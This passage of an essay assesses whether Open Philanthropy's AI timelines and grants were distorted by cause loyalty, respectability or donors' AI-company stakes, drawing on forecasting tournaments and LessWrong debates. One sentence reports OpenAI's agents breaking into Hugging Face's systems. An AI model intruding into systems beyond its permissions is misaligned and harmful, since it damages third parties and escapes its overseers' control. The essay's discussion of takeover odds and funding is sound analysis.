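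That could mean AI was improving faster than the attention and investment around it. Prieto, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had doubts about this reading. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations, and the number of papers over a few months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT was released or very soon after.

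Open Philanthropy published a test that could have embarrassed it, and the forecasts it funded did not exaggerate AI progress. But outsiders made those forecasts, so none of this directly shows what Open Philanthropy's own staff believed.

### People who were already worried

Belief in the cause should inflate forecasts most among people who already think AI is dangerous. Such people made up most of the 421 respondents to a survey that asked for predictions about 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

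| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
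| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were too optimistic about AI on only one of the five benchmarks, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. Their clearest exaggeration was of public concern, since they expected other Americans to start worrying about technology much sooner than those Americans did. One would expect that mistake from people who spend their time around others who are worried. Cotra ranked third out of the 421 respondents, so whatever made the forecasts in her 2020 report too slow doesn't seem to have lasted.

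Other worried forecasters did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. *2025 in AI predictions* found that notable predictions about that year mostly overestimated AI, though people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions. A funder that relied on the forecasts its friends discussed most could therefore become too alarmed, even if its friends' median forecast was about right.

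### How much the direction of the errors shows

If loyalty to the cause had simply led Open Philanthropy to exaggerate AI progress, its main forecast would probably not have been so slow. But bias can make a forecast earlier than it should be, and the forecast can still turn out too late. Suppose the evidence in 2020 supported a forecast of transformative AI in 2060, and loyalty to the cause moved the estimate to 2050. If transformative AI then arrives in 2035, the forecast will have been 15 years too late despite the bias.

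Testing this requires knowing what an unbiased analyst would have said. The superforecasters are the closest available comparison, and their dates were much later than Cotra's, which fits the inflation theory. However, they don't seem to have been well informed about AI. Hadshar reports that some of them used outdated figures for the price of computing, and so predicted future prices higher than what chips already cost. Many estimated the current cost of a training run and multiplied it by a modest amount, whereas Cotra had considered how much a company would be willing to pay for a system that could transform the economy. The gap is probably due more to her knowledge of the subject than to loyalty.

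The tournament's climate questions are a reason to be less sure of this. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps people tend to enter a field because they expect a lot from it, and the AI experts were lucky that theirs moved so fast.

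Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress wouldn't show that a funder's estimate of the danger was sound, because AI could advance very quickly without causing a catastrophe. In the tournament, the correlations between people's forecasting accuracy over the first three years and how worried they were about long-term risks were all close to zero.

Karnofsky's views on when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be have moved in different directions. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In his comment on Yudkowsky's post, he says that the top of that range would now be lower, perhaps around 50%, even though he expects powerful AI decades sooner than he used to. The range describes which opinions he finds reasonable, so lowering the top is not quite the same as lowering his own estimate of the risk.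 Still, he once ran the programme, and someone who only wanted to make AI safety look urgent would be unlikely to volunteer a change in the reassuring direction.

Unlike benchmark forecasts, estimates of extinction risk are also sensitive to how the question is worded. In a related survey, members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. The employee thought it would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities, but nobody had tested this. If the effect were even a thousandth as large for a funder's staff, the wording could move their estimates across almost any decision threshold.

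Tournament participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Someone whose only stake was in AI safety would have no reason to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war, so a general outlook on danger probably explains more of the disagreement about AI risk than a stake in one cause does. Effective altruism could have encouraged that outlook, though, since the movement treats all three as serious threats.

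### Pressure towards respectable figures

Yudkowsky thinks the pressure towards respectable opinions that he saw in the essay contest also made Open Philanthropy's forecasts too cautious, and a median of 2050 is consistent with that. He argues that the same pressure affects the superforecasters, because researchers know who pays them, so a funder can hire forecasters and receive a tiny probability of a gold medal.

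A commenter replied that the superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff and worried less about disaster. If they had wanted to please the organisation, they should have moved towards its figures. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, although it later gave the institute a $75,000 prize for the results. The commenter's simpler explanation is that nearly everyone, including investors, underestimated AI in the 2020s. People who advised Open Philanthropy made unusually large profits by betting on faster progress than the markets expected.

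Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy might have signaled to forecasters that it wanted them to be more reassuring than it was. But superforecasters would then have had to guess this secret wish and risk their accuracy prizes to satisfy it. He also accepted that they might have been honest but worse than Open Philanthropy at forecasting AI, which seems much more likely.

His charge is more plausible for Open Philanthropy's own reports. It fits how Cotra lowered her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, and Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that several smaller errors in her model were in the same direction. Something similar happened in the tournament. The experts began with much higher forecasts of training costs than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, which made them less accurate.

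Pressure to confirm the cause wouldn't require anyone to be dishonest. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that any bureaucracy can end up assigning a long report to someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. This would be very hard to detect from outside, because the author's reasoning would be genuine and the bias would lie in the choice of author.

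But most people would have found 2050 a shocking date. Even two years later, superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance by 2070, which suggests what cautious outsiders found reasonable. If Open Philanthropy had cared mainly about respectability, it could have chosen an estimate much closer to theirs. A wish to seem sensible may have made its estimates somewhat more conservative, but they were still far from respectable opinion.

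It is also too early to say that Yudkowsky's own expectations were much better. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, though he said the bet wasn't very serious. Another commenter infers a median forecast of 2028 to 2030 from the bet and a later remark. On that reading, he will have been closer than Cotra only if AI capable of replacing humanity arrives before about 2037, which the commenter thought slightly more likely than not. Yudkowsky replies that he never gave a date. He says he told Cotra that nobody knew, and that if he had to name a direction, her estimate was too late, which recent progress supports.

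The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then agree that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) also surveys a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly once a month. Their answers could show how far informed outsiders revise their views after each piece of news, which would be a much better standard for judging a funder's revisions than a single tournament. Coefficient Giving would have to publish its own dated estimates for anyone to make that comparison.

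## Accounts from staff, grantees and critics

Only the people involved can say whether a grantee softened a proposal to suit the funder or an employee kept an alarming view quiet, because forecasts and budgets don't record this. In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked for such accounts in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, which he posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Several people who had worked with Open Philanthropy or taken its money replied, as did Karnofsky.

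### Whose estimates controlled the money

Yudkowsky alleges that two mild beliefs determined who got funding before ChatGPT. One was that powerful AI was probably at least 30 years away, and the other was that it had at most a 10% chance of ruining humanity. He remembers Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect its funding to be decided on roughly those premises.

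He set a strict test for anyone who wanted to prove him wrong. They had to show that someone with a more alarmed view had controlled a substantial amount of money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such a view. Showing that it tolerated dissenters, invited them to give talks or kept asking them to parties wasn't enough. This seems a good test, because an organization gives up little by listening to dissenters.

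He also counted only opinions from before ChatGPT. In *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky explains that ChatGPT changed which opinions drew contemptuous looks. That matters for his theory that a wish to seem respectable shaped Open Philanthropy's estimates.

Some of the replies nearly pass his test. The commenter who said that staff aimed most of the AI safety money at early and dangerous scenarios also thought Carlsmith's report "silly" at the time, and believed that most people working on the AI grants put the risk of a takeover higher than Carlsmith did. If so, the report that outsiders took for the organization's view contained a lower risk estimate than most of the people recommending the grants would have given.

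Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his own reasoning since 2010 has led him to think that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. He thinks he differs from Yudkowsky mainly because they disagree about how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology, and less because of social pressure on what people say.

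But Muehlhauser wrote this well after ChatGPT's release, so it relies on his memory. He also distinguishes his own reasoning from his overall view, which gives weight to other people's opinions and has not consistently reached "probably". Giving weight to other people's opinions is sensible when they know things you don't, but it could also let social pressure affect an estimate without anyone noticing, since you have to choose whose opinions to count.

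The replies did little to persuade Yudkowsky. He compares the situation to a sinking ship where one passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. A man in an expensive suit stands up and announces that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. A few passengers who had started to listen to the warning sit down again.

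One commenter objected that the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early. Yudkowsky accepts that the man's effect depends on what would have happened without him. In 2016 most people acted as though AGI was very far off, so an estimate of at least 10% within 20 years probably alarmed more people than it reassured. The effect is less clear for 2020, at least among people who already took AI risk seriously.

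### Private dates and published ones

Yudkowsky had also accused effective altruists in Oxford of expecting AI too late, but he seems to have been wrong about them. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran an exercise there in which eight people, including himself, each drew a curve of when they expected AGI without seeing the others'. The medians of their curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle date, 2034, is 16 years before Cotra's median, although she was forecasting something defined differently.

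William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, admits that his views on timelines at the time were wrong. He recalls that in 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines, and that many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than the estimate in Cotra's report.

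This evidence weakens the charge that late dates controlled Open Philanthropy's grants, but it also makes the published date look more like a product of caution. If many advisers privately expected AI around 2030, there must be some reason the best-known report gave 2050. Cotra may have disagreed with them, since she was trying to derive a date from evidence instead of polling her colleagues. Still, Open Philanthropy's readers would have learned something from seeing both dates.

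Ord's figures became public eight years after the exercise, when they made his colleagues look good. If all eight had said 2080, he might have had less reason to mention the exercise. As a remedy, a commenter on LessWrong suggested publishing hashes of beliefs that one can't publish openly. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but the writer can release the text later and prove that it hasn't changed. If a funder published a hash of its staff's estimates every January and released all the estimates after five years, it could keep its worries private until then without being able to choose which ones to reveal.

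### What grantees thought the funder wanted to hear

A former grantee gave the most detailed account of staff trying to avoid influencing the people they funded. The grantee had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that Open Philanthropy supported. Researchers there once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question. The person refused to give it because they didn't want grantees fitting their views to the funder's. The grantee found this frustrating and argued that the researchers were much too opinionated to change their views that way.

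Yudkowsky remembers staff telling him exactly which premises to address, while the grantee remembers staff refusing to reveal theirs. These memories could both be accurate, since Open Philanthropy had many employees and the conversations may have taken place years apart. But withholding the premises works only while grantees can't guess them, and grantees could have read the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith as soon as they appeared.

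The grantee admits that researchers may have adapted to the funder anyway, but thinks people deferred to Open Philanthropy mostly because they thought its staff were good thinkers, and less because it had money. The grantee sees just as much deference to Yudkowsky among rationalists, and thinks both groups underestimate how much they defer. If that is right, a second large funder would not make researchers much more independent unless people also admired its staff.

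Another commenter asked Yudkowsky why a funder's attitude should spoil the work of presumably earnest researchers. He answered that the funder selects people who suit it, and that researchers know implicitly "where their bread is buttered". He had no estimate of how much each effect matters.

It would be useful to know whether funders choose groups that already share their views or groups change what they say to please funders, because staff can prevent only the second by keeping their own views secret. Suppose 20 research groups apply for money, ten that expect AI soon and ten that expect it late. The funder approves two of the groups that expect it soon and six of those that expect it late. Three quarters of the groups it funds now expect AI late, although none changed its forecast to please the funder. To correct this, the funder would have to let people with different views each control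 part of the budget, much as Tallinn's evaluators do at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Researchers who do adjust their views for money need to be less afraid of losing it. Yudkowsky once received a personal gift of cryptocurrency from a donor who, as he understood it, partly wanted him to have enough savings to speak his mind, or change it, if he needed to. By his account, he had already sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. The first time was in 2001, when he realised that making AI safe might be a problem and told the institute's main financial supporter, who had backed it on a different premise.

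Few funders could give every grantee a financial cushion like that, and a researcher with savings may still want the respect of colleagues. But it would cost a funder little to promise a year's notice before ending support, whatever the grantee publishes.

Some critics give up for reasons other than money. Yudkowsky published a long critique of Cotra's method and believes it had roughly zero effect on Open Philanthropy. He says he had predicted this, and so put no more effort into changing an organisation he considered irredeemably broken. Another commenter, who considers people with low estimates of AI risk "biased beyond hope", still thought this verdict too harsh, because Cotra shortened her timelines considerably two years after her report. A funder with a reputation for ignoring critics will hear from fewer of them, and may take their silence as evidence that its reasoning is sound.

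### The grant to MIRI

One commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy feared losing credibility if it seemed close to MIRI. The commenter also recalled a grant report in which Open Philanthropy said it could have given MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. This recollection can be checked against the report.

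The commenter's memory is partly right. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and considered a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. But it said it rejected the larger grant primarily because of strong reservations about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives as an additional reason that a large grant might have signalled a stronger endorsement than was warranted, especially as the organisation had made few other grants in the area.

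That worry about reputation may be legitimate. Other donors might have taken a $3 million grant to mean that Open Philanthropy had judged the research favourably, when its judgement was unfavourable.

Four technical advisers and eight academics reviewed papers that MIRI had chosen, and Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. They concluded that the work they reviewed was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its staff.

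Two details in the write-up bear on Yudkowsky's larger charge. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. So in 2016 the possibility of early transformative AI already counted against a grant to the organisation most worried about AI. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI's unusually high estimate of the danger as one reason to fund it, because it wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail.

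The review was less independent than the number of reviewers suggests. Three of the four advisers were Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, the friends whose judgement Karnofsky relied on for his estimate of when AI would arrive. The fourth, Paul Christiano, had thought about these problems longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The write-up also includes the complaint that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. This could be a fair point, but it is also what one would expect if the commenter's rumour were true.

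MIRI (2016) welcomed the $500,000 as its largest grant so far. A year later Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million over three years, mainly because of a very positive review by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had made several other AI grants by then, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach. It remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a further $2.65 million over two years.

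This could be seen as open-mindedness, since one strong piece of evidence changed a decision that the organisation had defended at length. A less charitable reading is that a funder that keeps asking reviewers will eventually find one who loves the paper. If one reviewer in ten would love a mediocre paper, a funder that asks nine has a 61% chance of finding at least one who does. Open Philanthropy partly protected itself against this by describing the kind of reviewer it had previously been unable to find, but it published the description only after finding one.

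The larger grant still fits poorly with the theory that Open Philanthropy kept its distance from alarmists to look respectable, because Open Philanthropy aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget and said so on its website. The grants are more consistent with an organisation that doubted the research, shared MIRI's values (as both write-ups mention) and cared somewhat about appearances.

### Reputation and the principal donor

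The evidence that reputation affects funding is stronger for the principal donors than for the staff. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that some of Open Philanthropy's staff still wanted to support. Around the end of that year, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had also said it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift. Good Ventures still paid for plenty of work that involved talking to Republicans, and Open Philanthropy recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors.

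This mattered for AI policy because Republicans were about to take control of the White House and both houses of Congress. A funder that cared only about results would presumably want good contacts with whoever is in power.

Muehlhauser argued that the refusal made little practical difference. His team had searched for years for right-of-centre groups that could reduce the danger from AI and had found only a few that met its standard, although millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for them. A critic in the same discussion replied that funders had partly caused the shortage, because people don't start organisations that they expect the largest donor to reject. Muehlhauser invited anyone who knew of good candidates to refer them to him. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because his team would receive few good proposals in either case.

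The critic also expects Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates to be least accurate on subjects where Good Ventures has strong opinions connected with reputation, because Open Philanthropy depends on staying in agreement with Good Ventures and repeated disagreements would damage the relationship. The critic says staff consider whether anyone would fund a grant before deciding whether to evaluate it.

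Suppose an officer has time to investigate one of two proposals. The first would do 12 units of good but has a 50% chance of being approved by the donor, and the second would do 8 and faces no objection. The officer can expect 6 units from investigating the first and 8 from investigating the second, and reasonably chooses the second. Nobody has falsified an estimate, but the organisation never produces one for the better proposal, so the donor never learns how much good would probably be lost by refusing it.

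Another participant in the discussion said that donors are entitled to refuse work that conflicts with their values. That person asked only that donors be open about it, because someone who learns that the main funder will never support their field might do better to take a well-paid job and donate to it. Openness also keeps the estimates accurate, because if a principal donor says "this would do a lot of good and I still don't want my name on it", the staff can record the true figure and look for another funder.

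The critic thought Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024, but Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team. Either way, other donors supplied money in 2025, so staff had somewhere else to take a grant that Good Ventures didn't want.

### Fear of criticising the people who pay

The critic accepted that Open Philanthropy's staff were happy to work with people who criticised them, but suspected that Good Ventures was less tolerant. The critic's "honest best guess" was that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very much affect whether a grant went through, and that criticising Open Philanthropy would matter too, though much less.

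This is only a guess, and the critic offered no example of a grant lost in this way. But it can do harm even if it is false, because a grantee who believes it will keep quiet and never find out that speaking up would have been safe.

Testimony like this is useful for learning how pressure might work, but nearly useless for estimating how common it is. Suppose a funder has 500 grantees and five of them publicly say that they softened a conclusion to please it. Those five could be the only grantees who did so, or they could be the 2% who confessed out of 250 who did. In Yudkowsky's debate nobody reported having changed an estimate to please Open Philanthropy, but this is also weak evidence, because people who did so may not have noticed, and those who noticed have little reason to admit it.

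An outside organisation could survey all the grantees anonymously and ask whether they had ever withheld a conclusion because of a funder. Asking about several funders would show whether the problem was worse with one than with the others. The survey would cost very little compared with a year of AI safety grants.

### Money in AI companies

Some AI safety funders also have money in the companies that build AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI. More such donors are coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Berger compares that to four or five Gates Foundations.

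Philanthropic money can pay for scrutiny of AI companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports with a $36 million grant.

It isn't obvious which way a stake should bend a donor's estimates, because several beliefs about AI are good for the share price and only some of them favour safety grants:

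| Belief | Value of AI shares | Case for AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI will arrive soon | Higher | Stronger |
| AI is powerful and harmless | Higher | Weaker |
| AI is dangerous, but research can make it safe | Higher, if customers and governments agree | Stronger |
| AI is so dangerous that governments must stop it | Much lower | Stronger for campaigns to stop it, weaker for slow research |

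The third belief is the most comfortable for someone who owns AI shares and has spent years funding AI safety. It suggests that the grants were wise and that the companies can carry on. Owning shares may therefore distort a donor's choice of remedy more than their estimate of risk, by making technical research more attractive than a campaign for a pause. But many people with no shares also prefer research to a pause, so a portfolio full of research grants is weak evidence that the donor's shares influenced it.

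If a donor plans to give the shares away, a pause would hurt good causes as well, but that loss is small compared with the harm an AI catastrophe would do. Suppose a pause would halve the value of a $10 billion holding. At the earlier figure of $5,000 per life, the lost $5 billion would have saved a million lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a pause that cut the risk by 0.0125 percentage points would save as many. A donor who cares about results should therefore give the holding almost no weight when judging a pause, and should oppose one only on other grounds, such as a belief that it wouldn't work or would make things worse.

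Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and said that this was partly why Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions. Scholl, in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, thought the conflict of interest would be even more alarming if Karnofsky went on to influence national policy, and guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from an AI pause. Asked about converting the equity into cash, Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her Anthropic shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

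He later joined Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he was as gloomy as most of the company's critics about how humanity is handling the arrival of AGI. But he argued that a frontier AI company can reduce the risk, and that Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out of the race. This is the third belief in the table, and he has a large financial interest in it. He had worried about AI for years before Anthropic existed, so the shares can't explain why he began to worry, but they could help explain why he thinks building AI is compatible with that worry.

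People who doubt that AI is dangerous sometimes argue that safety researchers find danger because funders pay them to look for it. The same argument applies more strongly to AI companies, whose employees would lose far more from strict regulation than a safety researcher would lose by changing fields. An AI company may also gain from alarm, if talk of world-changing power attracts investors or costly rules keep out smaller rivals. Discounting everyone with a stake in the answer would leave very few people who know the subject.

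Grants to critics of AI companies offer a more direct check on the donors. After some readers doubted that people connected with Open Philanthropy often criticised the leading companies, Muehlhauser posted a list of examples from its staff and grantees that a colleague had collected. The list wrongly included two journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser corrected it after a reader asked. He called it a convenience sample, so it isn't evidence of how often grantees hold back, but it does show that some people who depend on Moskovitz's money have been willing to criticise the industry he invested in.
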